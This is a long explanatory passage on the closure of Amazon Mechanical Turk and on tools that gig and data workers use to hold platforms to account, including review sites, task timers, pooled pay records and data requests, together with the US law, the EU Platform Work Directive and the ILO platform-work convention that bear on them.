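The only reason on the banner was an "assessment" of Amazon's services, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reported that the company had published nothing else. A spokesperson later told reporters that Amazon was focused on its customers' experience. Pawloski thought the site had been in decline for several years, as Amazon spent less on it and newer companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific recruited people to train AI models. She also knew workers who still worked on the site full time and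 were worried.

In *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), Amazon promised to pay for all approved work on each worker's usual schedule and to send out tax documents. On 12 November it extended the deadline for workers to check their payment settings by a month, to 30 November. Workers can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027, so anyone who wants proof of their work and earnings needs to save a copy before then. The notice does not offer compensation for lost income or help finding other work.

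Workers also lost their records. A Turker with 100,000 approved tasks had spent years building a rating that got her better work, but on another platform she starts as a beginner. *'Losing a piece of my life'* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a mixture of nostalgia and anxiety on the workers' forums just before the closure.

Requesters also had less reason to be honest in the last month, and they could still reject work for thirty days after the closure. In the economists' model, fear of a bad reputation keeps a requester honest only if he expects to need workers again, and no requester would need them again on Mechanical Turk. It is not known whether many requesters cheated.

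It is also unclear what will happen to Turkopticon's reviews. Each is filed under a requester's Amazon identifier, which no longer leads anywhere, and the button beside the requester's name has no page to appear on. But many of those requesters will hire through other sites, and workers there could still look them up by name. The archive is also a rare record, in workers' own words, of how thousands of employers behaved over more than seventeen years. The organisers could keep a read-only copy online, but they would have to keep paying for a server and protecting the reviewers' email addresses. Deleting the addresses first would leave them much less to protect.

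## Choosing among other kinds of worker-run tool

When Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, Turkers had to look for work on sites where employer reviews might not help them. Reviews let a worker avoid one requester and choose another. Someone who delivers groceries for a single app has no such choice, because the app's company sets the pay. Many people who label data for AI companies are in the same position. Workers, unions and researchers have built other tools for these jobs.

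| Kind of tool | What it collects | Who supplies it | What it can prove | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer ratings | Opinions and reports about each employer | Workers who write reviews | Which employers treated reviewers badly | Reviewers use different standards, and some are not workers |
| Timers | Minutes and pay for each task | Software on workers' computers | What a task pays per hour | Nobody has timed a new task, and workers fear surveillance |
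| Pooled pay records | Screenshots or account histories | Workers who volunteer them | Who gained and who lost from a change in pay | Too few people join, or the platform cuts off access |
| Data requests | The company's own files on each worker | The company, where the law obliges it | How the company divided money and work | The process is slow, and the files have gaps |
| Outside scores | Contracts and interviews | Researchers or unions | Whether a platform meets a published standard | Scores go out of date, and platforms can ignore them |
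| Workers' own research | Interviews and personal accounts | The workers who do the research | How a harm happens and what it does to people | It cannot show how common the harm is |

### Timing the work

A reviewer who reports an hourly wage has to remember how long a task took, but software can time it. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, built a browser extension called Crowd-Workers that recorded when Turkers started and finished each task, pooled the times, and let people sort tasks by estimated hourly pay. As Callison-Burch (2014) explained in *Crowd-Workers*, Amazon advertised the reward for each task but did not indicate how long it would take.

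Hara and colleagues used the extension's logs to find that the median Turker earned about $2 an hour. In the same logs, requesters had rejected only 0.6% of tasks with a recorded outcome. Workers had returned 12.8% of all tasks without submitting them, and this unpaid work took up nearly a third of the recorded hours. This is surprising given how many complaints were about rejection. One reason may be that a worker who gives up on a broken task has no rejection to be angry about, so she may not think to review the requester.

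Both figures have limitations. The extension recorded the outcome of fewer than 30% of tasks, and the hours lost to rejection don't include the damage to workers' approval ratings. The typical returned task lasted 28 seconds but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long tasks must have made up most of the time. Workers had probably accepted some of these and forgotten them.

Working time is also hard to measure. Suppose a worker accepts five tasks at once to reserve them, then does them one after another in two minutes each. A timer that starts when she accepts each task records 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, although she worked for only 10. If each task pays 20 cents, her wage appears to be $2 an hour instead of $6. Hara and colleagues calculated median hourly wages between $1.77 and $2.11, depending on how they treated overlapping tasks and short gaps.

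A builder also has to decide whether to count work between tasks, such as searching for the next one, when calculating hourly pay. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 Turkers for a week with a plug-in. A third of their time on the site was unpaid, and counting it lowered their median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83.

TurkerView combined timing with reviews. According to the *Platform economy database* of Eurofound, an EU agency, members reported on wages, whether the pay was appropriate, how well requesters communicated and how fast they approved work. The launch post, *Introducing TurkerView.com*, warned that a script for showing the pay on individual tasks would have nothing to display unless people sent in their times. The first workers to reach a new task therefore got no help from it. In *TurkScanner* (2019), researchers used times from earlier tasks to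 predict a task's hourly pay before a worker started it.

TurkerView reported that its core users' average pay rose 30% over 2018 and 2019, but the tool probably caused only part of the rise. The figure covers people who joined in the first few months and were still using the site in 2019, and workers whose pay had not improved were more likely to have stopped using it. The figure also leaves out the time between tasks, and there was no comparison group.

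Over the same period, core users' opinion of tasks paying between $7.25 and $10.50 an hour fell by almost 11%. TurkerView responded by taking the opinion scores off its public site and, from July 2020, defining "underpaid" as less than the federal minimum wage plus 15% for self-employment tax, or about $8.34 an hour. It defined "fair" pay as at least the highest minimum wage in any US state, plus the same 15%. A company could simply announce such a standard, which Turkopticon's organisers had been unwilling to do.

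Workers also have to know how to use the numbers. In *Becoming the Super Turker*, Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020) surveyed Turkers who had completed more than 10,000 tasks and earned more than the federal minimum wage. On average, those who used TurkerView would not accept work from a requester who paid less than $8.29 an hour. The researchers, who had built neither TurkerView nor Turkopticon, turned the answers into a simple rule for choosing tasks. Over two weeks, novices who were taught the rule earned more than a group who worked as usual. This is a good reason to teach new workers how to use a rating tool, though, as with Turkopticon's ratings, not everyone could have gained at once.

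Eurofound listed Crowd-Workers as inactive by February 2026, and the closure of Mechanical Turk left TurkerView with no new tasks there to time.

### Pooling pay records

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company that Target owns, used to pay its shoppers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the bill, so a $50 order paid $8.75. In 2020 it began moving them to a formula it did not publish. Gizmodo quoted the company as saying the new pay was "based on effort and not on the value of the order".

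Some shoppers suspected a pay cut. Organisers asked them for screenshots of their pay histories and typed each order into a spreadsheet by hand, which took hours. Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with them and Coworker.org to build a text-message service, the Shipt Calculator, that did this automatically:

1. A shopper texted screenshots to a phone number.
2. Software read the bill, the pay, the tip and the date of each order.
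3. It worked out what the old formula would have paid. If the shopper had received a different amount, it marked the order as paid under the new formula.
4. After sending ten orders, the shopper could text "PAY" to see how the change had affected her. She could also compare her pay with the local average if at least ten other shoppers in her area had registered.

Shipt had published the old formula, so the researchers could compare each payment with what the same order would have paid before. This kept them from mistaking a busy month or a run of large orders for a change in the formula. In *Bargaining With the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) analysed 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers. The average shopper gained 57 cents an order, but just over 40% were earning less, and half of those had lost at least 10%. Coworker.org's campaign report, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces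 Pay of 40% of Workers*, drew on 213 shoppers and found that 41% were earning less.

The same thing can happen when the average stays the same. Suppose an app pays couriers $4 an order plus 10% of the bill, then switches to $4 plus $1 a mile. Five couriers each deliver the same number of orders.

| Courier | Average bill | Average distance | Old pay per order | New pay per order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
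| Ana | $60 | 4 miles | $10 | $8 | −$2 |
| Ben | $70 | 5 miles | $11 | $9 | −$2 |
| Cara | $50 | 4 miles | $9 | $8 | −$1 |
| Dev | $40 | 6 miles | $8 | $10 | +$2 |
| Ella | $30 | 6 miles | $7 | $10 | +$3 |
| Average | $50 | 5 miles | $9 | $9 | 0 |

Three of the five have lost money, and the company can truthfully say that average pay is unchanged. Under the old formula, Ana's orders might have paid $6 one day and $14 the next, so a $2 fall could look like a run of small orders. Even if she noticed it, she could not tell whether other couriers had lost money too. Pooled records can show this if whoever runs the pool compares each courier's new pay with her own old pay, since the average alone would hide the losses.

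The Shipt sample was small, with 140 shoppers. If they had been chosen at random, the share of all shoppers who lost money would probably have been between about 34% and 50%. But organisers recruited through social media and workers' forums, and people who suspected a cut had more reason to send screenshots, so the share may have been lower. When Calacci and Pentland wrote their paper, no workers' group had used the service without their help.

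Calacci later helped build FairFare, which collects records from ride-hailing drivers without screenshots. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe in *FairFare* (2025) how they designed it with a union in Colorado. They first suggested putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid, but union members pointed out that drivers could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. The final version asks drivers to log in through Argyle, a company that retrieves people's pay records from the platforms they work for, and then imports their whole trip history.

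The union's 45 drivers contributed 76,625 Uber rides, on which Uber kept an average of 30% of the fare. Drivers who answered a survey thought Uber was taking 55% of their fares and considered 21% fair. Uber was actually taking 33% from these drivers. Pooled data can therefore correct workers' beliefs as well as a company's claims. But the researchers had removed rides on which Uber lost money, so the average overstates the share Uber kept.

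Organisers used the figures while negotiating a Colorado law that requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers what passengers paid. Two of them said the research had informed the bill, and they particularly valued examples of rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more. The researchers could not trace any of the law's wording to their data. They also admit the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise a team they hoped to keep working with.

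FairFare is much easier for drivers than sending screenshots, but it can collect only the data Argyle can access. When the researchers built it, Argyle's Lyft records did not include passengers' fares, so the researchers could not calculate Lyft's share of them. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the United States had joined FairFare.

### Asking the company for its own records

In Britain and the European Union, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a London non-profit, makes these requests for gig workers who authorise it. Because the company itself supplies the records, it cannot easily claim they are forged or misremembered.

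*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, using data from 258 British drivers on more than 1.5 million trips. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip and stopped showing drivers what the passenger paid.

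The researchers had complete records for 114 drivers for the year before the change and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £18.52 to £17.07.

Uber had said that its share was stable. The mean did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and Uber took the largest shares from the most expensive trips. Suppose a driver does one trip for £10 and another for £30. If Uber takes 25% of each, it keeps £10. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the mean is still 25%, but it keeps £13. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, had risen from £8.47 to £11.70.

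The researchers do not blame dynamic pricing for everything. Drivers said Uber had also been recruiting heavily, which would leave everyone waiting longer between jobs. The drivers had volunteered for the study, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain.

The company also decides what the files look like. Uber sent about 40 to 45 files for each driver, with nothing to link a payment to a trip, so the researchers had to match them by time. For a year from February 2022, the column that had held the passenger's fare contained something else, so the researchers could not work out Uber's share for that period.

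When a company refuses a request, workers may have to go to court. According to Calacci and Pentland, a Dutch court in 2021 ordered Uber and Ola, a rival company, to share data with drivers and reveal details of their automated decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further, finding that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts with too little human involvement and had to explain those decisions. This was a clear win, but it came more than two years after the drivers went to court, a long time for someone who cannot work.

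Calacci and colleagues write that companies' failure to comply hampered Worker Info Exchange's efforts to pool drivers' data. The Uber study shows that the method can still work, but it took a two-year partnership in which researchers regularly worked from the organisation's office and had to write software to make the files readable.

### Outside scores and workers' own research

A person deciding which platform to join needs to compare whole companies. Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores platforms out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform must show that workers earn at least the local minimum wage after their costs to get the first point for pay, and at least a living wage after costs to get the second. Fairwork's researchers interview workers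 and managers, read contracts, and award a point only when they find enough evidence.

A platform that scores zero for pay could still score eight out of ten overall, so the separate marks are more useful than the total. Workers also cannot learn from a high management mark which of a platform's thousands of employers reject good work.

FairCrowdWork took a similar approach to online platforms. The German union IG Metall ran it with worker organisations in Austria and Sweden, and Silberman worked on it after joining the union's staff. It surveyed workers on each platform and reviewed the terms they had to accept. Workers had more reason to trust a union with their complaints, though a platform's managers might expect it to be hostile. Scores like these need regular updating because a platform can change its pay or contract soon after they are published.

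Outsiders can only score problems they have thought of. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Turkopticon's organisers joined, data workers choose their own questions and publish the results in forms such as essays and films. The idea goes back to a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Calacci and Pentland trace a later version to Italy in the 1960s, where activists used research on workers' own experience to understand rapidly changing workplaces and organise.

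Turkopticon's organisers contributed to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report whose main concerns, according to Turkopticon, are low pay, unpaid downtime, unclear platform policies, unstable accounts and the mental toll of the work. Workers could have reported some of these problems on Turkopticon's review form, but it had no score for how a task affected the person doing it.

Fifteen detailed accounts can show how a company's rules hurt people and suggest questions for a larger survey, but they can't show whether 5% or 50% of its workers have the same trouble. Publishing them is also risky, because a manager may recognise someone who describes a small team, and many data workers have signed confidentiality agreements.

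### Matching the tool to the problem

Someone choosing a tool can start by asking what a worker could do with the information it provides. Ratings are useful on a platform with many employers, if a worker can afford to turn some down, because she can act on them at once. Prolific is an example, since researchers post their own studies there and participants pick among them. A timer also helps where tasks are short and many people do the same one.

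If one company assigns the work and sets the pay by formula, ratings will mostly show that everyone is unhappy. Pooled pay records are more useful because they can show who is losing money and by how much, which gives workers evidence to take to the company, a journalist or a legislator. People who label data or evaluate AI systems could pool dates, minutes and payments without copying anything from the tasks themselves, but they should check whether their contracts restrict discussing pay. In countries with strong data rights, workers can request their data from the company to fill gaps in their own records, but it is sensible to collect screenshots while waiting for a reply.

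To reopen a closed account, a worker needs evidence about her own case and somebody with the power to overrule the company. Ratings and pooled pay records are not enough. Washington State gives ride-hailing drivers a right of appeal and compensation for a wrongful closure. For example, a driver who earned $12,600 in the 84 days before Uber wrongly closed her account averaged $150 a day, so she would be owed $6,000 plus interest for 40 days without work.

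*FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) extended FairFare to do this calculation for the drivers' union that handles appeals. Staff had spent about 25 minutes taking screenshots of a driver's past earnings, and another two to three hours writing the report. With FareShare, each step took two or three minutes. In a three-month trial, drivers linked 178 accounts, but the records for 35 of them failed to arrive. Uber's security system also emailed at least one driver in Seattle about a login from Chicago, which was alarming for someone already in trouble with the company. Staff kept taking screenshots as a backup.

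The union's results were already good before it had the software. Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for its help got their closures overturned. That figure leaves out drivers who did not qualify or never asked, so it is not the share of all closures that were wrong. The results suggest that the right of appeal mattered far more than the tool, which mainly saved staff time. In a state without such a right, the same report would show a driver what she had lost, but the company could ignore it.

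Some drivers could not collect the evidence because the company locked them out of the pages that showed their earnings, as Amazon did to some Turkers in 2024. Whatever tool it chooses, a group should encourage members to save copies of their pay records and messages regularly, while they can still log in.

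## What worker-run tools need from the law and from platforms

A worker who has saved her pay records can show what a company did to her, but usually nobody has to look at them. Turkopticon had a similar weakness. Accountability consists of explaining, judging and imposing consequences. In more than seventeen years, Turkopticon achieved some of this with requesters but very little with Amazon.

| | Requesters | Amazon |
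|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Some replied to reviews, but none had to | Staff met the organisers and sent short replies, rarely with reasons |
| Judging | Workers published hundreds of thousands of reviews | Workers criticised its conduct without seeing its records |
| Imposing consequences | A terrible rating roughly halved the speed at which work came in | Some bad publicity, which may have helped to get individual accounts reinstated |

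Workers judged requesters quite well, even without Amazon's figures. In the economists' audit, the requesters they had rated badly did pay less and reject more work. Workers had less success getting explanations, because a requester who typed "X" as his reason for a rejection could just as easily ignore a bad review. Bad reviews had real consequences for small requesters and could warn other workers, but they did nothing for workers who had already lost money. A court or an appeals body could have made the requester pay those workers.

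Amazon was harder to judge because workers could not see how its software assessed them, and Turkopticon's form had no score for how Amazon ran the site. In *Algorithms of Suspicion*, Irani (2026) looked for clues in Amazon's patents. One from 2011 describes how software could calculate each worker's error rate from test questions and comparisons with other people's answers. This is weak evidence of what Amazon did, since companies patent many things they never use, but workers had little else.

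Amazon also offered little when it admitted a mistake. After it locked out the woman whose son worked on the same wifi network, it gave her a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings. At the median wage of about $2 an hour, someone working 20 hours a week would have lost $80 over those two weeks.

### Whether the platform or an outsider should run the ratings

Amazon could have run employer ratings itself. Silberman and Irani call that an integrated reputation system, and they call one run by outsiders, like Turkopticon, independent. They do not think either kind is always better.

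A platform has the staff, money and complete records, but its income comes from requesters. If a requester posts 100,000 tasks at ten cents each and approves 70% of the work, Amazon earns $1,400 at a 20% fee. Amazon might lose his business by showing workers that he rejects the other 30%, and the workers who would benefit from the warning pay Amazon nothing.

An outside group does not have this conflict of interest, but it has to find its own ways to get information the platform already has. Turkopticon collected fairness scores from workers partly because it had no access to rejection rates. Crowd-Workers, the timing extension, read the figures from workers' account pages, a method Silberman and Irani thought might break easily. Amazon could also cut off outsiders' access, as it did when it disabled Dynamo's method of registering workers.

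When Amazon staff invited design suggestions, at least one worker asked them to publish requesters' rejection rates. Amazon had not done so by early 2016, but by 2022 it was showing approval rates. Although these came from complete records, they misled workers who trusted AI Insights, a requester whose 99% approval rate was based on one earlier batch. The rate would have been more useful if Amazon had also shown the number of batches. Workers' comments would have helped too, and an outside group may collect franker comments than Amazon would.

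Silberman and Irani suggested several ways of combining the strengths of the two systems, including a cooperative in which workers would own and manage the platform. It would need to cover its costs but not maximise profit, so it would have less reason to protect requesters who cheat. Some conflict of interest would remain, though. If one requester supplied 40% of the work, members would hesitate to publish that requester's rejection rate. A cooperative would also have to persuade requesters to leave cheaper sites.

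A regulator or an independent certifier could instead require platforms to run ratings that meet a set standard and to open them to auditors. Auditors could compare the published rejection rates with the platform's records and check that staff had not quietly removed bad reviews. They could also read a sample of rejected answers, which Turkopticon's moderators could never do.

Another arrangement would require platforms to pay for ratings run by a separate organisation, share the relevant data with it and show the results on their own pages. Silberman and Irani compare this to the way newspapers used to separate their journalists from their advertising staff. They describe that separation as a thing of the past, which suggests that the independence of a ratings organisation may not last either.

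The ratings need not cost much to run. On a platform where requesters pay workers $20 million a year, a levy of 0.5% would raise $100,000, enough for a part-time programmer and some moderators. The levy would add a twentieth of a cent to a ten-cent task. This looks like the most promising of the designs, provided the law fixes the amount. A platform that could decide each year whether to pay could use the money to influence the ratings.

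Turkopticon's founders thought the quickest step would be for public agencies, unions or foundations to support tools that already exist. The Open Society Foundation gave Turkopticon this kind of support. Its grant paid for organising but could not give the organisers access to Amazon's data.

Whoever pays, an outside tool needs a few things that only the platform can provide:

- each requester's rejections and total submissions, both recent and all-time
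- anonymous proof that a reviewer has worked for the requester she is reviewing
- notice before the platform changes the pages or interfaces that the tool depends on
- a promise not to suspend workers for using the tool or writing reviews

Amazon already had the data for the first two. It could reasonably have left out requesters with only a handful of submissions, because one rejection out of three is very little evidence about a requester.

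### Whether Turkopticon did Amazon's work for it

A critic could argue that Turkopticon harmed workers in the long run by making Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT) bearable. Workers who might have quit stayed because they could avoid the worst requesters. Decent small requesters found workers more easily and paid Amazon its fees, while volunteers provided protection that Amazon should have provided. Turkopticon's founders, Irani and Silberman, conceded much of this in 2013, writing that their tool "sustains and legitimizes AMT by helping safeguard its workers". They had hoped that Amazon would build safeguards into its own site, but reported that it had not.

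But workers who had just lost a day's pay needed to know by the next morning which requesters to avoid. The criticism also assumes that without Turkopticon, conditions would have become bad enough to force Amazon to act. Mechanical Turk had already run for more than three years before Turkopticon existed, and the complaints workers were making by 2008 had not forced Amazon to do anything. Amazon could also easily have replaced anyone who left. Withholding the warnings would have hurt workers and probably would not have made Amazon act.

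The criticism is stronger when a platform can point to volunteers' work instead of changing its rules. Amazon came close to this when it recommended the Turkers' guidelines to academic requesters but left requesters free to ignore them. A group can make this harder for a platform by publishing its demands alongside the tool. It can also keep records that a lawyer or regulator could use. A review with a date, a price and a count of rejections is far more useful for this than a fairness rating of 2 out of 5.

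### Minimum pay and lost accounts under US law

In 2012 a Turker sued the requester CrowdFlower on behalf of workers in the same position. The class action, *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, accused the company of breaking the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law that sets the minimum wage. The Act protects only employees, so the workers needed to show that CrowdFlower employed them, whatever their contracts said.

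Crowd workers had a helpful precedent in *Donovan v. DialAmerica*. DialAmerica sent people cards with names on them and paid them per card to find the telephone numbers from home. It called them independent contractors, but in 1985 the courts decided that they were employees and entitled to the minimum wage. Irani and Silberman describe this home work as an earlier version of the work on Mechanical Turk. But the home workers got all their cards from one company, while a Turker might work for dozens of requesters in a day.

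CrowdFlower settled in July 2015, so the court never ruled on whether the workers were CrowdFlower's employees. The settlement helped the workers in the case but gave other Turkers no ruling to use against other requesters.

Most requesters would have been poor targets for such a suit. Suppose a Turker worked 1,000 hours in a year at $2 an hour, earning $5,250 less than she would have at the federal minimum wage. If she had divided her time equally among 300 requesters, each would have owed her $17.50, less than the cost of a lawyer's letter. Suing made sense only against a company that had hired many people, as CrowdFlower had. A worker-run tool could help lawyers find such companies, because its reviews show which requesters workers complain about most.

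American law offered even less help to Turkers who lost their accounts. Contractors had no general federal right to an explanation or a review. Washington State's right of appeal, which the FairFare researchers' software was built to support, covers ride-hailing drivers. California requires online marketplaces to give sellers written reasons for suspending them, but the law exempts information that would hinder fraud prevention. Irani points out that a state privacy law has a similar exemption. Amazon's software usually flagged Turkers over concerns about fraud, so a law with this exemption would not have helped them where they most needed it.

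Companies say that cheats would learn to avoid detection if they knew how it worked. Irani replies that security researchers expect a secure system to withstand an attacker who knows its design. This is a good principle for locks and codes, but fraud detection relies partly on cheats' habits, which they could change if they knew what was being tracked. The platform could still tell a suspended worker which fact counted against her without publishing its whole method. If Amazon had told the woman in the wifi case that two accounts were using the same connection, she could have explained why in one email.

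Contractor status can also limit what workers do together, because US antitrust law treats independent contractors as competing businesses. They may be breaking that law if they agree not to work below a certain price. Publishing what requesters pay is much safer than organising a refusal to work for less than $10 an hour, and a group planning such a refusal should get legal advice first.

### What the EU directive requires

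The strongest new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers platform work done in the EU, including online work as well as deliveries and taxis, wherever the platform is based. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone, the platform must prove that the person is not its employee. Turkers chose their own tasks and hours, so they might not have qualified, but most of the rules on automated management also protect self-employed people.

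The directive applies to platforms that organise work. Amazon's software enforced the thresholds that kept workers out of tasks and determined who became a Master, so it would have been hard for Amazon to argue that it only provided a venue.

| Article | What a platform must do | What it could have changed on Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Explain its automated systems in plain writing, including the main factors and the grounds for refusing payment or closing accounts | Workers would have learned how Amazon chose its Masters |
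| 9(6) | Let workers take their data elsewhere, including ratings and reviews | Turkers could have kept their records when the site closed |
| 10 | Have a person make any decision to suspend or close an account | Someone might have noticed that the mother and son were two people |
| 11 | Give written reasons, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct or compensate for breaches of workers' rights | Workers suspended in 2024 would have had a deadline to hold Amazon to |
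| 13 | Consult employees' representatives about major changes to automated systems | Nothing, unless Turkers had counted as employees |
| 17 | Tell representatives how many people work on the platform and, on request, their average hours and income | Organisers would not have had to rely on researchers' estimates |
| 20 | Give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and not monitor it | Organisers could have reached people who never visited the forums |
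| 22 and 23 | Not punish workers for complaining to it or using these rights | Fear of suspension might have silenced fewer people |

These duties would have mattered most when Amazon locked a worker's account. Amazon would have had to give the worker its reasons no later than the day of the suspension, along with a contact person who had the authority to discuss them. It would have had to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation if it could not. But a worker who asked for a review on day ten might not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

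The rule that a person must decide could also become a formality if one employee confirmed 500 suspensions a day. The directive partly guards against this by requiring enough trained staff with the authority to overrule the software. It also exempts "business users" from Article 11, but an earlier EU regulation defines these as people who sell to consumers through a platform, so the exemption probably doesn't cover people who label data for companies.

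Mass rejections are harder to fit into these rules. Article 11 applies to decisions that a platform's automated system makes or supports, including a refusal to pay. When AI Insights rejected more than 70,000 tasks, Amazon could have said that the requester made those decisions and Amazon only passed them on. Workers would have had a better case over what happened next, because Amazon's own system turned the rejections into lower approval ratings and then kept people out of other tasks. A review might have repaired their ratings without getting them their one cent per task. That would still have been a big improvement, because the workers who complained said the damage to their ratings was worse than the lost pay.

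The directive would have given Turkopticon's reviewers little protection from requesters. Its ban on retaliation covers workers who complain to the platform or go to court over their rights under the directive, so a requester who blocked a worker for a bad review would not have broken it. A worker Amazon suspended after she spoke to a journalist might not have had a claim under these articles either, though other laws might have helped her.

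Turkopticon's organisers might also have struggled to count as representatives under the directive, because they were an unelected committee of workers from several countries. Trade unions qualify, as do people whom platform employees freely elect under national rules. Representatives of self-employed workers have rights only where national law provides for them, and then mainly over personal data. The directive also allows organisations with a legitimate interest in workers' rights to take part in legal proceedings, and that role would probably have suited Turkopticon better.

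All this is hypothetical, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk two months before the rules were due to apply. The rules would not have covered most Turkers anyway, since a 2016 study that Irani cites found that almost 85% of them lived in the United States and 15% in India.

Many workers in the EU are still waiting too. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that only four of the 27 had done so. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as compliant, with about half of the other states debating bills. The fourth was Lithuania, judging by the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only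 four countries complied on time"; Haász, 2026).

The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed its own law. On the day of the deadline, a vice-president of the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions fear that some governments will weaken existing protections when they pass these laws. Under the directive, implementing it is not a valid reason to weaken protections, but a union might have to go to court to prove that this was a government's reason.

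### The new international standard

Most data workers live outside the EU, but an international treaty may eventually help some of them. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention covers data labelling and content moderation as well as in-person work.

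The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to companies that organise "and/or" facilitate work using automated decision-making. Amazon would have struggled to avoid that definition by calling itself a venue. Workers could ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that limited their access to work, and for a review if the platform closed their accounts. Governments must ensure that platforms involve people in this process, and must respect freedom of association and collective bargaining for platform workers, whether or not they are employees.

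The convention is much weaker on pay. Governments must ensure that platforms pay what they owe on time and in full, and that workers can ask for a review when an automated decision denies them money they are due. But Mechanical Turk's terms gave workers nothing for rejected work, so Amazon could have argued that nothing was due. The minimum wage applies only to people in an employment relationship, and governments need only consider extending it to others, so a Turker might have had all the convention's protections and still earned $2 an hour.

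The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after two countries have ratified it, so it could not apply anywhere before the middle of 2027. Ratifying countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where they see special problems, but they must consult workers' and employers' organisations first and report their reasons.

The United States and India, where nearly all Turkers lived, did not support the convention. According to Bot Populi, an online magazine, the United States voted against it and India abstained, as did Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. These governments could still ratify it, but they are unlikely to do so soon.

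### What a group could do with these rights

A worker-run tool in one of the four countries that met the EU deadline could start using the new rules now. Suppose a group in Italy represents people who label data at home for several platforms. It would need to check the Italian law, which may go further than the directive, and could then do the following:

1. **Collect the rules.** Any member can ask a platform for its written account of the automated systems that affect her. The group can publish the stated grounds for refusing payment and closing accounts next to its ratings of the platform.
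2. **Collect the records.** On a member's request, the platform must send her data directly to a third party, which could be the group. This is potentially the directive's most useful provision for a rating tool, because the group could count all its members' rejections instead of waiting for people to write reviews. Complete records would remove most of the error that arises when rejected workers are likelier than others to write a review, though members might still differ from other workers.
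3. **Track the deadlines.** When a platform suspends a member, the group can help her ask for a review the same day and record when the reply arrives. If 40 out of 100 replies come late, it has evidence for a regulator.
4. **Work with a union.** A union has clearer rights to information and consultation than an informal group. If the platform has more than 250 employees in the country, it must also pay for an expert to help their representatives examine its systems, so long as the cost is proportionate.

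The regulators who enforce data protection law also enforce these rules on automated systems, and can impose the same maximum fines. Data protection law would also apply to the group, because it would hold detailed records of what its members earned and when they worked. The group would need their consent, good security and a quick way to delete the records of anyone who left.
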